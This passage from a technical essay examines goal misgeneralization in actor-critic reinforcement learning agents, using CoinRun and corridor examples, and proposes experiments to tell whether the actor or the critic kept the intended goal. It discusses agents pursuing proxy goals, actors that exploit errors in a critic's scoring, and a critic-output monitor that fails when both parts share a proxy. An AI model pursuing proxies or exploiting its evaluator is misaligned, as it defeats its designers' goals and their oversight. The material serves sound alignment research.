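Garcin and colleagues make the contrast clearer with an invented task in which an agent inspects parts on an assembly line and accepts or rejects each one. The agent sees the specifications for the current level, the parts on the line and the part it is inspecting. A correct decision earns more than a mistake. The episode ends when the agent accepts a defective part or when no parts are left.

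A perfect actor needs to distinguish only two situations, "accept this part" and "reject this part", and can ignore how many parts remain. The most compact feature for a perfect critic is a count of the remaining parts. If each correct decision earns 1 and there is no discounting, the value under perfect play is 3 with three parts left and 2 with two parts left, whether or not the current part is defective.

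An actor that received only this count could not tell good parts from bad. Its best policy would be to reject everything, which at least avoids ending the episode early. Garcin and colleagues conclude that a single set of features will generally not be optimal for both actor and critic, where "optimal" means the smallest set of features that loses no performance. A large enough shared network could still carry both the count and the condition of the part. Its features would be less compact, and the actor might learn to use the count in some accidental way, but the actor could act perfectly.

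### Four measures of information

Garcin and colleagues tested whether real networks specialize like this by measuring mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It is 0 when the two are independent. If you can always tell from an agent's features which of 200 equally common levels it is in, the mutual information between features and level is the natural log of 200, or about 5.3.

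At the end of training, the team sampled 4,096 time steps and estimated how much information the features contained about four things. The table shows how these estimates changed when PPO agents in Procgen had separate networks instead of a shared one.

| What the features reveal | Actor | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| How much reward is still to come | +37% | +41% |
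| Which action the agent took between two consecutive observations | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two observations are consecutive | −96% | +324% |

Most of this matches the assembly line example. Knowing whether the current part is defective doesn't help predict whether the next one is, so an ideal actor's features at one step would not help identify its features at the next. An ideal critic's features would help, because the number of remaining parts falls by one at each step. Level identity matters more to the critic because future reward depends on the rest of the level.

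An agent with separate networks also outperformed a shared network with four times as many parameters, so the gain did not come from size alone. But Raileanu and Fergus cite earlier experiments from *Phasic Policy Gradient* in which simply separating the networks made training drastically worse, because the actor lost the steady learning signal that value prediction gives to shared features. The performance benefit of separation seems to depend on details of the implementation, but the specialization appeared in all three algorithms that Garcin and colleagues tested.

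The team also proved a limit on how much an actor's performance can drop on new levels. If no return exceeds *D*/2 in size, and the agent trained on *n* levels, then the average return on new levels falls short of the training average by at most

√(2*D*²/*n* × *I*)

where *I* is the information that the actor's features carry about the level. For returns between 0 and 10 and 200 training levels, this comes to 2√*I*. An actor whose features fully identify the level could lose up to 4.6 points, and one whose features reveal nothing about it could lose none.

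### Information is not a goal

That guarantee covers new levels of the same kind as the training levels, but not levels with the coin in a different place. An actor that always goes right needs no information about the level, so the limit on its loss is zero. It would do as well on ordinary new levels as in training, but it would still run past a relocated coin.

The four measures have a similar limitation because Garcin and colleagues took them on training levels, where no such measure can distinguish an intended goal from a proxy that always accompanies it.

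An actor and a critic can use different information and still have the same goal. In the assembly line example, the features of a perfect actor and a perfect critic have almost nothing in common, yet both serve the goal of sorting parts correctly. Conversely, an actor and a critic could both have features that locate the coin, while the actor avoids the coin and the critic predicts reward near it.

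We learn more from finding that information is missing from a part's features than from finding it there, because neither part can respond to what its features leave out. Measuring information can therefore rule out a goal, if the measurement covers the unfamiliar situations, but it can't show that a part has one.

### The critic's influence on the training data

The table shows that, unexpectedly, the actor's features contained 37 per cent more information about future reward with separate networks, even though the actor isn't trained to predict value in that setup. Garcin and colleagues considered two explanations. Training on the advantages might lead the actor to extract the same information as the critic, or the critic might influence the actor's behaviour so that the agent visits places where the screen itself contains more information about future reward.

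To decide between them, the team calculated what fraction of the information on the screen the actor's features retained. For information about future reward, it was 89.3 per cent in the shared design and 90.1 per cent in the separate one, a difference smaller than the margin of error. The screens contained more of this information, and the actor had not become better at extracting it. When the team gave the critic an additional training objective that arranges its features by differences in value, the agent likewise tended to collect observations that revealed more about future reward, and it generally performed worse.

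Garcin and colleagues attribute this influence to the critic's role as a baseline. A baseline provably adds no bias, but it does change the individual updates, like the −67.5 and +25 in the earlier example. Training uses a limited number of these updates, and each one alters which states the agent visits next, so two critics that would give the same average update can still lead an agent to different data. A PPO critic is also rarely just a baseline. When λ is below 1, its predictions for later states affect the average update too.

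The actor also influences the critic, because it determines which states the critic learns from. Mastikhina, Sreenivas and Castro (2025) studied this in *Optimistic critics can empower small actors* by shrinking only the actor. They trained SAC agents to control simulated robots, with actors that had 32, 5 or 1 per cent of the usual number of weights. Performance fell as the actor shrank and, more surprisingly, the full-size critic overfitted more. They measured overfitting as the critic's error on 11,000 steps from a normal agent's training, divided by its error on its own agent's data.

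A high ratio means the critic does badly in states that a normal agent visits but its own agent may not. To test whether the data were responsible, the team trained a full-size actor on the data a small actor had collected, and it also did worse. The smallest actor generally improved when it learned from a full-size actor's data, at least in the tasks where shrinking the actor had hurt performance most.

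Mastikhina and colleagues suspect that the cause is overly low value estimates. SAC trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates to counter the overestimation seen in DDPG. With small actors, these estimates were too low and the actor's choices were less varied, so the agent explored less. Using the average or the higher of the two estimates often restored much of the lost performance. Standard remedies for overfitting in the critic raised its estimates but improved performance little. The effects were weaker in agents that learned from images.

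An earlier paper, *Honey, I Shrunk The Actor* (2021), found that actors could often be 70 to 97 per cent smaller without any loss of performance. The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to, because the earlier paper searched for a suitable size for each task and algorithm, while Mastikhina and colleagues applied the same reductions everywhere. Both are compatible with the idea that choosing an action takes less capacity than predicting a return. Mastikhina and colleagues also found that an actor with too little capacity narrows the range of experience its critic learns from. The critic then has to extrapolate in more of the states an experimenter might want to test.

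### Right choices, scrambled values

If an agent's behaviour depends only on which action has the highest value, training can distort the values of the other actions without much effect on the score. Korkmaz (2026), in *How to Lose Inherent Counterfactuality in Reinforcement Learning*, found a case of this in agents trained to resist adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes to an image designed to make a network choose the wrong action. (This resistance differs from the robustness of a critic that keeps the intended goal.) These agents have no separate actor; they learn *Q*(*s*, *a*) and take the action with the highest value. Their training adds a penalty whenever a small change to the image could bring another action's value close to or above the best action's.

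Korkmaz constructed an example with three actions whose correct values are 1, 0.5 and 0.4. Changing these values to 1.2, 0.4 and 0.48 reduces the penalty. The best action still ranks first, but its value is now too high, and the other two are in the wrong order. The penalty lowers the value of the second-best action, which can put it below a worse one.

The experiments used three Atari games. Korkmaz forced trained agents to take either their second-ranked or their lowest-ranked action in a random share of states and measured the loss in score, where 0 is no loss and 1 is a fall to the minimum score. These are the averages over all shares from none to every state:

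| Game | Standard training: second, lowest | Attack-resistant training: second, lowest |
|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 0.191, 0.398 | 0.449, 0.311 |
| RoadRunner | 0.247, 0.393 | 0.414, 0.345 |
| Freeway | 0.302, 0.311 | 0.351, 0.241 |

For standard agents, the lowest-ranked action did more damage, as it should, although the difference in Freeway is within the margin of error. For the attack-resistant agents, the order was reversed in all three games. This consistent reversal fits the three-action example better than it fits Korkmaz's description of these agents' values for unchosen actions as random. Random values would make both substitutions about equally damaging.

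The attack-resistant agents also predicted higher returns than the standard agents but earned similar scores. Korkmaz calls such values "misaligned", meaning that they do not match the returns the actions lead to. None of the three games separated an intended goal from a proxy, so the scrambled rankings are errors about what actions lead to, not evidence that the agents valued something else.

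## Which part governs behaviour when they disagree

The same disagreement between actor and critic can have opposite results in two agents, because agents differ in which part chooses their moves. An agent may run the actor alone, or it may search through possible moves and score them with the critic. If training continues after deployment, the critic can also change the actor.

In the five-cell corridor, the agent trained with the coin in cell 5, but the coin is now in cell 1. A robust actor goes left to the coin, while an actor with the old proxy goes right. A robust critic predicts 10, 9 and 8.1 in cells 2, 3 and 4, while a critic with the old proxy predicts 8.1, 9 and 10. The benchmark is an agent whose actor and critic are both robust. In other agents, only one of them may be robust, or neither may be. If neither is, they may share a proxy or have different ones, as in CoinRun.

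### The actor on its own

PPO uses the critic only for training. Once training stops, the actor selects every action, and deleting the critic's output would not change any of them. An agent with a robust critic and an actor that goes right therefore walks to cell 5 and collects nothing. If the actor is robust and the critic has the old proxy, the agent takes the coin despite the critic's error. The actor also determined the outcome in CoinRun when the agent ran through the permeable wall.

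The critic can still be useful at this stage if a separate program monitors its output. As the agent walks from cell 3 to cell 4, away from the coin, a robust critic's prediction falls from 9 to 8.1, and the monitor could raise an alarm. If the policy and the critic both have the old proxy as their goal, the prediction rises from 9 to 10, and the monitor would not detect the problem.

### More training with the true reward

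A robust critic can start to correct its actor before the agent has found the coin. In cell 3, the critic's values give a one-step advantage of 0 for stepping left and −1.71 for stepping right, so training makes stepping right less likely.

But each round also fits the critic to the returns the agent collects, which are zero while the actor keeps going right. When the critic's values have fallen by half, the gap between the two steps has also halved, to about 0.86. If the values reach zero before the actor learns to go left, the agent can find the coin only by chance. An actor that goes left 1 per cent of the time takes two steps left in a row from cell 3 only once in 10,000 attempts. Whether a robust critic corrects its actor therefore depends partly on which changes faster. It also depends on λ, because when λ is 1 and episodes are complete, the critic's later predictions cancel out and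 so cannot steer the actor towards the coin.

A robust actor with a misgeneralizing critic has the opposite problem. In cell 3, the critic with the old proxy gives the correct step left an advantage of −1.71 and the step right 0. The first updates would push the actor away from the coin if λ were 0, but with λ at 0.95 the reward that follows makes up for most of the error. The first step has an advantage of −0.09 if the actor goes left twice and takes the coin, and −1.69 if it goes right and then comes back for the coin. The actor keeps going left, and its successes correct the critic. In a long level, the reward may come too late to offset as much of the critic's error.

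If neither part is robust, the agent has to learn from coins it meets by chance. These are common in CoinRun, but a coin the agent runs into on its way right reinforces its old habit of going right. Only coins off its usual route reinforce different behaviour.

An experiment by Langosco and colleagues suggests that such habits can persist despite much contrary evidence. They trained agents in mazes where the goal appeared at random within a region in the top right corner, and varied the size of the region. Agents kept using location as a proxy for the goal until the region was quite large. These agents trained in the varied mazes from the start, so the experiment doesn't measure how quickly an established habit would change.

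### More training without the true reward

A deployed agent often has no true reward to learn from, because nobody records whether it reached the coin. If the program records a reward of 0 at every step and training continues, the critic learns to predict 0 everywhere. PPO's bonus for randomness then pushes the actor towards random moves. The agent would lose its goal this way even if its actor and critic were both robust.

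Designers might instead freeze the critic and train the actor on its values alone, with a one-step advantage of γ*V*(next state) − *V*(state). A critic that still values the old proxy would then teach a robust actor to go right instead of left, since a step left from cell 3 scores −1.71 and a step right scores 0. Because this advantage leaves out reward, further training would not correct the mistake.

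If the reward is missing, a robust critic would turn a misgeneralizing actor towards the coin, but the actor would learn to stop beside it. Taking the coin from cell 2 scores 0 − 10 = −10, because the episode ends and no future value remains. Stepping back to cell 3 scores 0.9 × 9 − 10 = −1.9, so even a robust actor trained on these scores would learn to avoid the last step. Although the critic's values correctly predicted the reward, they cannot replace it in training.

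### Search that consults the critic

A search simulates several moves, scores the positions they lead to and picks the move with the best score. Suppose it counts any real reward it reaches and uses the critic's value for the position where it stops. From cell 3, a one-step search with the old-proxy critic gives 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29 for left and 0.9 × 10 = 9 for right, so the agent goes right whatever its actor would have done.

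A search two steps deep reaches the coin and gives 0.9 × 10 = 9 for going left twice. Even if the critic valued the empty cell 5 at 10, going right twice would be worth only 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. The deeper search goes left although the critic is still wrong, so the critic matters most when the reward is too far away for the search to reach. This correction works only if the search uses the true reward, not just a learned model of it.

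The actor can still determine the outcome, because the search examines only the moves the actor proposes. If the actor gives "left" a probability of 0.01 and samples five moves from its policy, the chance that "left" is among them is about 5 per cent. With 100 samples it is about 63 per cent. A robust critic therefore cannot correct the agent's behaviour when the actor never proposes the right move, though a robust actor can also protect the agent from a bad critic by not proposing the harmful moves that critic would favour.

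### Agents with no separate actor

Agents that choose actions directly from learned action values, *Q*(*s*, *a*), have no separate actor that could disagree with those values. If the values rank actions by the old proxy, no other part of the agent can steer it to the coin.

The learned values can still contradict one another. Suppose *Q* in cell 3 is 8 for left and 9 for right, but the highest action value is 10 in cell 2 and 8.1 in cell 4. An agent that picks the action with the highest *Q* goes right, while one that uses the same values to look a step ahead goes left. Training reduces such contradictions in the states it covers, but the values may not agree elsewhere.

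The table shows where each agent ends up. The entries for search apply to a short search that considers every move and starts with the coin out of reach. The entries for agents with no actor apply when their action values have the same goal as the critic in that row.

| Robust parts | Actor alone, frozen | Training, true reward | Training, frozen critic's values only | Search with critic | Action values, no actor |
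|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Coin | Coin | Beside the coin | Coin | Coin |
| Critic only | Right-hand end | Coin, if the actor turns round before the critic's values fade | Beside the coin | Coin | Coin |
| Actor only | Coin | Coin, perhaps after a setback | Right-hand end | Right-hand end | Right-hand end |
| Neither, same proxy | Right-hand end | Right-hand end, until chance rewards change the actor | Right-hand end | Right-hand end | Right-hand end |
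| Neither, CoinRun's two proxies | Through the wall | Through the wall, until chance rewards change the actor | Near the wall | Near the wall | To the wall, perhaps through it |

In the CoinRun row, only the difference between the first and last columns needs explaining. An agent without an actor may go through the wall because the best action beside the wall in training was always to move right, onto the coin. Moving right could still have the highest action value there, even if a critic's state values peaked at the wall.

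### Is the critic in charge?

People disagree about which part of an actor-critic agent should be called the source of its goals. The forum post *Human preferences as RL critic values*, whose author has worked on computational models of the brain's dopamine system, argues that a critic may govern most human behaviour. It compares the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, to an actor and the dopamine system to a critic.

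The evidence comes mainly from animals. If a red light comes on three seconds before a mouse gets food, the mouse's dopamine system learns to respond to the light. If food follows only half the time, the response is roughly half as large. The post extends this to abstract human preferences, such as valuing freedom, but acknowledges that there is no direct data on such complex cases.

According to the post, if one component supplied an artificial agent's values, designers could read or edit that component instead of trying to understand the whole network. For example, they might prompt the system to think about human flourishing, then raise the value its critic gives to the concepts that are then active.

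In the discussion below the post, the author argues that the critic is important because it trained the actor, so it is in charge "minus generalization errors". The author also argues that the critic evaluates the outcomes an agent imagines before acting.

The training premise fits DDPG, whose actor learns from reward only through the critic, better than PPO, whose actor also learns from rewards directly. It does not apply to a language model trained with GRPO, which has no critic. Even where the premise is true, it describes only how the actor learned its behaviour. In the corridor, a critic that taught the actor to go right may have no way to stop it after training ends. The exception for generalization errors also excludes from the claim most disagreements that arise out of distribution, because those errors cause them.

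The premise about imagined outcomes is true of agents that search with a critic, but not of an actor running alone. The author accepts something similar for people, writing that a habit may not involve the critic until the action is over, and perhaps not even then. An agent without an actor falls between these cases because it uses its learned values to choose actions but doesn't need to imagine any outcome.

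The same limits apply to editing the critic. Changing a PPO critic's values would not affect a frozen actor. It would change behaviour if the agent used the critic in a search, or gradually through further training. The hope expressed in the post depends on both effects, because it assumes that the critic's estimates would govern planning and train new habits over time.

### The heroin example

A commenter objected to the post, saying that heroin would excite their reward system but that it would be wrong to say they prefer heroin. Over a lifetime, the critic has trained the actor into habits that lead away from the drug, although the critic would respond strongly if the person tried it. Someone who extracted only the reward circuitry from the brain would miss information needed to learn the person's values. The commenter argued that if the person became addicted and began to value heroin,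 that change would be in the actor too.

The post's author replied that both parts would store the change and that the critic would probably learn faster. The author also thought the critic was very much involved in the decision to avoid heroin, because it gives a strongly negative value to an addict's life. On this account, the person imagines the drug and its consequences, and the critic's total value for them is negative.

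The actor and critic in this example could agree before the person takes the drug, even though one dose might change both. A critic predicts the reward from the person's current behaviour, so if the person would put the syringe down, an accurate prediction includes no reward from using it. The apparent disagreement comes from how the critic would respond to the drug or what it would learn from it, not from what it predicts now.

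The example does show that a large potential reward need not be a present goal. cfoster0 makes a similar point in *All of cfoster0's Comments + Replies* about a monk who may foresee that narcotics would feel intensely rewarding. We can't tell from that prediction alone which goals drive his behaviour.

In reply to cfoster0, the forum user michaelcohen argued that an agent's deeper reasons may not matter for predicting its behaviour. On this view, a game-playing agent that learns what counts as success by observing its reward, and then pursues success, is deliberately optimizing reward whatever its ultimate motive. This is a fair point about an agent that uses its estimate of reward to choose actions, but it doesn't establish that every trained actor works that way. An actor that simply moves right chooses its actions without such an estimate.

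### ActorCriticBot

The most direct argument that the actor governs behaviour is an online one about an imaginary agent called ActorCriticBot. The critic's outputs shaped the bot's actor during training, but the actor doesn't seek high outputs from the critic.

Suppose the bot earned money for doing tasks, and its critic would rate counterfeiting money at least as highly. The bot never counterfeited any in training, so no update strengthened the behaviours that lead to it. The actor responds to features that preceded reward in the past, such as progress on the task, rather than listing possible plans and choosing the one the critic would rate highest.

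The other side gave an example in which the critic's mistake did affect training. If the critic overrates blue diamonds, training reinforces actions that obtain them especially strongly, and the actor may learn to respond to blueness. A capable actor given blue paint in a new environment might then paint diamonds blue. The actor would not copy every error in the critic, but there is no reason to expect the actor's errors to cancel the critic's.

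These examples are compatible. The agent encountered blue diamonds in training but never counterfeit money, so only the critic's error about blue diamonds could have influenced the actor's training. The actor can also paint diamonds without aiming for high value estimates from the critic. If someone corrected the critic after training without updating the actor, the actor could keep painting diamonds.

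Part of the argument assumed that gradients flow from the critic into the actor and carry detailed information about the critic's errors, as they do in DDPG. In PPO, the critic affects an actor update only by helping to determine the advantage, which is a single number. An advantage of +3 means that an action went better than expected, but it doesn't show that the critic responded to the colour blue. The actor can still learn the error if blue diamonds regularly bring larger advantages.

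A more capable actor might learn to predict the critic's ratings internally and use those predictions to plan. It would then behave as if it consulted the critic, even after an engineer had removed the critic. This is the main weakness in the ActorCriticBot argument, because knowing how an actor was trained is not enough to determine what computation it has learned. The permeable-wall test is some evidence that the CoinRun agent's actor had not learned to do this, because it did not follow the critic's lookahead policy.

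### Can errors in the critic attract the agent?

Both sides agreed that the ActorCriticBot argument does not cover an agent that chooses whole plans by their scores. In their example, the agent picks a plan *h* with probability proportional to exp(*U*(*h*)/*T*), where *U* is the score and *T* is a temperature. At a temperature of 1, if the scoring function overrates a plan by 5 points, that plan becomes about 148 (*e*⁵) times as likely relative to the others.

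One side of the debate argued that a sensible planner would not look for errors in its scoring. An agent that wants diamonds, on this view, has no reason to look for objects that merely fool its idea of a diamond, and would build on planning methods that had worked before. The other side argued that any search for high scores will tend to find flaws in the scoring.

The second argument applies even if the agent has no intention to exploit anything. Suppose 100 plans are equally good, and the critic's errors are independent and normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. On average, the critic will overrate the highest-scoring plan by about 2.5, or by about 1.5 if there are only ten plans. Restricting the search to familiar kinds of plan helps if the critic is more accurate on them, but choosing the highest score still favours overestimates.

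Continued training could also keep reinforcing an actor's search for flaws in the critic. For example, the actor might find a flaw every 100 updates, while the critic takes 50 updates to correct each one. The corrections would change only the critic, not the actor's tendency to look for flaws.

PPO doesn't always train the actor to follow the critic's mistakes. Suppose the agent moves from a state the critic values at 10 to a worthless state the critic values at 20. Neither this step nor the next earns a reward, and the second ends the episode. With a discount factor of 0.9, the one-step advantage is 0.9 × 20 − 10 = +8 for the first step and −20 for the second. When λ is 0, only the one-step advantage counts, so training encourages the first step. When λ is 0.95, the first step's advantage also includes most of the second's, which makes it 8 − 0.9 × 0.95 × 20 = −9.1, so training discourages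 the first step. The critic's mistake is a more serious problem when the outcome arrives much later or nobody records it.

### A critic with the true values

Langosco and colleagues wrote that differences like the one in CoinRun could cause goal misgeneralization even when the critic has learned the true value function. Their agent does not demonstrate this, because its critic's value estimates did not depend on the coin. But the claim follows from how a frozen actor works, if the "true" value function is the one for the best policy.

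In the training corridor, an actor that seeks the coin and one that goes right take the same steps, so even a perfect critic gives them the same advantages. After someone moves the coin, the critic may assign higher values to positions further left, but the frozen actor never uses those values to choose its actions.

This failure comes from how the actor generalizes, not from its disagreement with the critic. If the robust critic were replaced with one that has the old proxy, the disagreement would disappear and the actor would still move right. Under a search or further training, the disagreement can even help, because a robust critic gives the agent a way to turn back towards the coin. The situation the claim describes cannot arise in an agent with no separate actor.

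"True value function" could also describe the accurate critic, whose values in the changed corridor are all 0. A search using those values would have no guidance until it could reach the coin.

A second game from Langosco and colleagues illustrates how weakly a true critic can correct the policy. The agent earned a reward for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. In training, chests were twice as common as keys, so collecting every key made sense. In tests with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

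The researchers did not report the critic's values in this game. A critic with accurate values for the best policy would give a detour for a useless key a negative advantage, because the detour delays the remaining reward. But at a discount factor of 0.999, a ten-step delay reduces the value of that reward by only about 1 per cent. A frozen actor would keep making the detour, and further training would discourage it only through this small penalty.

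## Experiments that tell a robust critic from a robust actor

An experimenter has to test an agent's critic and actor separately to find out which one kept the intended goal. Hubinger (2019) raised a related question in *Concrete experiments in inner alignment*. He asked whether researchers could detect and discourage unintended goals more easily if they had a learned reward model as well as a learned policy, and what would change "if you just have a Q function", which predicts the return for each action. He left the question open. A PPO critic resembles a Q function in that its output combines what earns reward with how soon the agent will reach it.

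Two of his proposals come close to an answer. In one, researchers train an agent where several simple goals explain the reward equally well, then test it in situations where those goals diverge. Langosco and colleagues later did this for policies. In the other, the agent plans with a learned prediction of reward. Researchers compare that prediction with the true reward, train the agent on the inputs where estimates differ most, and compare again. Neither proposal compares an agent's policy with its value function. Six experiments could make that comparison. Langosco and colleagues ran one of them and part of another on their CoinRun agent.

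### Varying the coin and the wall independently

The simplest experiment requires no further training or play. The experimenter takes a frame from a CoinRun level and draws it four ways: with neither a coin nor an end wall, with only the coin, with only the wall, and with both. The critic then gives a value for each version. These invented values show what four different critics might output:

| What raises the value | Neither | Coin only | Wall only | Both |
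|---|---|---|---|---|
| The coin | 6 | 9 | 6 | 9 |
| The wall | 6 | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| Either, in equal parts | 6 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 9 |
| Only a coin beside a wall | 6 | 6 | 6 | 9 |

The last row shows why the experimenter needs all four versions. Someone who removed the coin only from scenes with a wall would see the value fall from 9 to 6 and might conclude that this critic values coins wherever they are.

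Langosco and colleagues ran a version of this test on 950 images. The coin made no discernible difference at any stage of the level, including the end, where a critic that valued only the combination of coin and wall should have shown an effect.

Comparing each frame with an edited copy of itself would make the test more sensitive than comparing separate groups of images. If the coin's effect varies from frame to frame by 2 points on a 100-point scale, 100 matched pairs give a margin of error of about 0.4 points, compared with nearly 3 points in the earlier example with separate groups.

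A critic that doesn't respond to the coin may be accurate about an actor that runs past it. To rule this out, the experimenter can draw the coin where the actor is about to run into it. The critic's value estimate may also drop just because an edited image looks unlike anything in training. Erasing a crate about the same size as the coin would show how large this effect is.

### Putting the goal and both proxies in different places

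The critic's values alone don't show what the agent would do, so a second experiment starts the agent at a junction with three equally long branches. They lead to the coin, the critic's suspected proxy and the actor's suspected proxy. For the CoinRun agent, the critic's proxy would be a wall and the actor's would be open space to the right. The experimenter records which branch the actor takes, then places the agent at points along every branch to find where the critic's value is highest.

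| | Value highest near the coin | Value highest near the wall | Value highest at the far right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Actor goes to the coin** | Both robust | Only the actor robust | Only the actor robust |
| **Actor goes to the wall** | Only the critic robust | Neither robust, same proxy | Neither robust, different proxies |
| **Actor goes right** | Only the critic robust | Neither robust, different proxies | Neither robust, same proxy |

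The branches must be equally long because discounting lowers the value of anything further away. The experimenter should swap the coin and the wall in half of the levels, in case the agent prefers one branch for some other reason. The open space has to stay on the right because that direction is the suspected proxy.

The permeable-wall test was similar to this experiment. It separated the wall from the space to its right, and the result matches the middle cell of the bottom row. But the agent had no coin to choose at that point, so the full three-way version is still a proposal.

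The same team's maze test of colour against shape suggests another precaution, which is to exclude mazes where the layout determines which object the agent reaches first. The agent followed colour in 89 per cent of 102 trials, not counting mazes where it had to pass through the object of the right shape to reach the one of the right colour. In those mazes, reaching the right shape first would not show that the agent preferred it.

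The three-branch experiment can test only proxies that someone already suspects. If the critic responds to a feature that no branch contains, its values will be about equally low in every branch. They will also be low in every branch if the critic is accurate, because its actor goes right and misses the coin.

### Letting the critic choose the moves

The lookahead policy turns a critic's ranking of states into behaviour that an experimenter can score. The score is how often the agent comes within one step of the coin, because an agent following this policy may turn back just before touching it. If the lookahead policy succeeds and the actor does not, only the critic is robust.

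CoinRun's discount factor of 0.999 makes it hard to test whether the critic values states nearer the coin more highly. The coin is worth 10, but the correct values one step nearer to it and one step further away differ by only about 0.02. If the critic's errors in the two states are independent, with a standard deviation of 0.1, it will rank the states correctly only about 55 per cent of the time. Repeating each action for 20 steps before comparing values raises the difference to almost 0.4. With the same errors, the critic then ranks the states correctly more than 99 per cent of the time.

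The experimenter must also check that the lookahead policy can reach the coin in ordinary levels. PPO does not directly train a critic to choose between neighbouring states, and the language-model critics could barely pick the best of five next steps even though they had looked well trained. If the lookahead policy fails in ordinary levels too, the critic may be too imprecise to guide the agent's actions.

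A failure that occurs only when the coin has moved is still ambiguous, because choosing the highest value also favours states that the critic overrates. Success is easier to interpret, because a critic whose values did not depend on the coin could lead the agent to it only by chance. Langosco and colleagues did not run this test. The divergence measure from the board-game study does not measure where the lookahead policy takes the agent.

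### Giving varied levels to one part at a time

None of these tests shows whether the actor's proxy came from the critic's. Testing that requires separate networks for the actor and the critic, and four groups of agents. All four groups train on ordinary levels, but they differ in whether the actor, the critic, both or neither also trains on levels with moved coins.

| Part that trains on moved coins | Test behaviour if the actor inherits the critic's goal | Test behaviour if the actor learns its own goal |
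|---|---|---|
| Neither | Goes right | Goes right |
| Critic only | Goes to the coin | Goes right |
| Actor only | Sometimes goes to the coin | Goes to the coin |
| Both | Goes to the coin | Goes to the coin |

The critic-only group is the most informative. One reason to expect its actors to go right is that, in ordinary levels, a critic that responds to the coin can give the same advantages as one that responds to the wall.

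Giving this group's critic the right data is hard. If its own actor plays the levels with moved coins and runs past the coins, the critic learns that a coin off the actor's route brings no reward, so it becomes accurate but not robust. Training a robust critic would require episodes from another agent that does collect the coin.

In the actor-only group, the advantages come from a critic that has never trained on moved coins. Setting λ to 1 and using complete episodes removes the resulting bias but makes the updates noisier.

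A change to the critic can also improve the actor without passing on a goal. In *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics*, only the critic received the index number of each training level, but agents with the better of two such critics scored 40.8 per cent higher on unseen levels across the 16 Procgen games.

The paper attributes the improvement to less averaging across levels. Suppose the average return is 9 in one level and 3 in another, but the critic predicts 6 for both. An action that returns 8 in the first level is below average there, but it gets an advantage of +2 instead of −1. These errors cancel out in the average update but still change individual updates.

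The experiment therefore needs a fifth group, whose critic trains on additional ordinary levels. Only a larger improvement than that group's would suggest that the actor had learned about coins from its critic. Garcin and colleagues found that a separate critic influences which observations its agent collects, so even then the actor would not be fully isolated from the critic.

The share of levels with moved coins also matters. In CoinRun, moving the coin in 2 per cent of levels made a large difference. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, standard training still produced proxy-seeking agents in two of three maze games until about 10 per cent of levels separated the goal from the proxy, while 1 per cent was enough in the third. If moving the coin in a few levels has no effect, the share may have been too small.

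The experiment is a proposal, but researchers have already trained the policy and the value function on different schedules. In *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Moon, Lee and Song (2022) updated the value function less often than the policy but with more data in each update. They varied the amount of data but not the kind of level.

### Training the actor on a frozen critic

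An experimenter can also freeze the critic and use it to retrain the actor, setting every reward to 0 and continuing the actor's training in levels with moved coins. Only the critic's values can then draw the actor to a particular place.

| Where the actor ends up | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Beside the coin | The critic is robust |
| Beside the wall | The critic's proxy is the wall |
| Still going right | The critic shares the actor's proxy, or its values differ too little to change the actor |
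| Moving at random | The critic's values are flat, and the bonus for randomness has taken over |

With complete episodes, the test works only if λ is below 1, because otherwise the critic's later predictions cancel out.

PPO implementations also commonly rescale advantages to have the same spread in every batch. If the critic's values are nearly flat, rescaling turns tiny errors into a strong training signal. Repeating the procedure with a randomly initialized critic would show how far the actor drifts from such effects alone. If the actor and critic share a network, training the actor would also change the critic's features, so a frozen copy of the whole network should supply the values.

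An actor that stops beside an object is hard to interpret. Marklund and colleagues describe an agent that learned to play the video game *Private Eye* from a learned reward. It moved left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding, and sometimes jumped towards the suspect but missed. They suggest that the learned reward was high for almost catching the suspect, which is a different error from confusing reward with future value. Similarly, if an actor stops beside the coin, we can infer that the critic's values rise towards the coin, but not why.

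The retrained actor and the lookahead policy should end up in the same place. If only the lookahead policy reaches the coin, the actor may never have tried the right moves during retraining. Langosco and colleagues did not run this experiment either.

### A precedent from animal learning

Psychologists use a similar method to find out whether an animal acts to get an outcome or out of habit. Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained rats to press a lever for one kind of food pellet and gave them another kind regardless of what they did. They then made one kind unpleasant by following it with an injection that causes nausea.

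In the test, the lever delivered no food. Rats that had learned to dislike the pellets they had earned by pressing pressed less than rats that had learned to dislike the free pellets. Without food, they couldn't learn during the test that pressing now led to something unpleasant, so their pressing must have depended on how much they valued the pellets. Psychologists call this procedure outcome devaluation. In later experiments by Adams, rats with much more practice kept pressing even after learning to dislike the pellets they had earned.

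An experimenter could run an equivalent test by first training an agent to collect coins and gems, each worth 10. They would then train only the critic, in small rooms unlike the ordinary levels, where each coin gives −10. Finally, they would return the agent to the ordinary levels, with no rewards and no further training. A frozen PPO actor would keep collecting coins, like the well-practised rats, because it doesn't use the critic to choose actions. An agent that searches with the critic should start avoiding coins immediately if what the critic learned carries over to the ordinary levels.

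The experimenter could also train both parts in the small rooms and see whether the actor avoids coins elsewhere. If it does, it may have changed its goal or learned a habit of steering away from anything that looks like a coin. Old preferences may also survive. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* found that agents trained on one object and then another still favoured features of the first, though nothing in the second stage made the first object unpleasant.

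### Comparing predictions with returns

The sixth experiment measures whether the critic is accurate. The experimenter notes the critic's value for a state, runs the agent from that state many times, and averages the discounted returns. In the five-cell corridor with the coin moved to cell 1, the comparison from cell 2 would look like this:

| Actor | Average return | Robust critic's prediction | Old-proxy critic's prediction |
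|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the coin | 10 | 10 | 8.1 |
| Goes right | 0 | 10 | 8.1 |

When the actor goes right, the robust critic makes the larger error, so an experimenter who treated small errors as a sign of robustness would pick the wrong critic. A prediction far above the return shows that the agent is not collecting the predicted reward, but it does not show whether the critic tracks the coin.

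The comparison can still rule out an accurate critic. One CoinRun agent collected moved coins in 59 per cent of levels, so an accurate critic should give the starting positions an average value below 5.9. Values near 9 would show that the critic has not adjusted to the moved coins.

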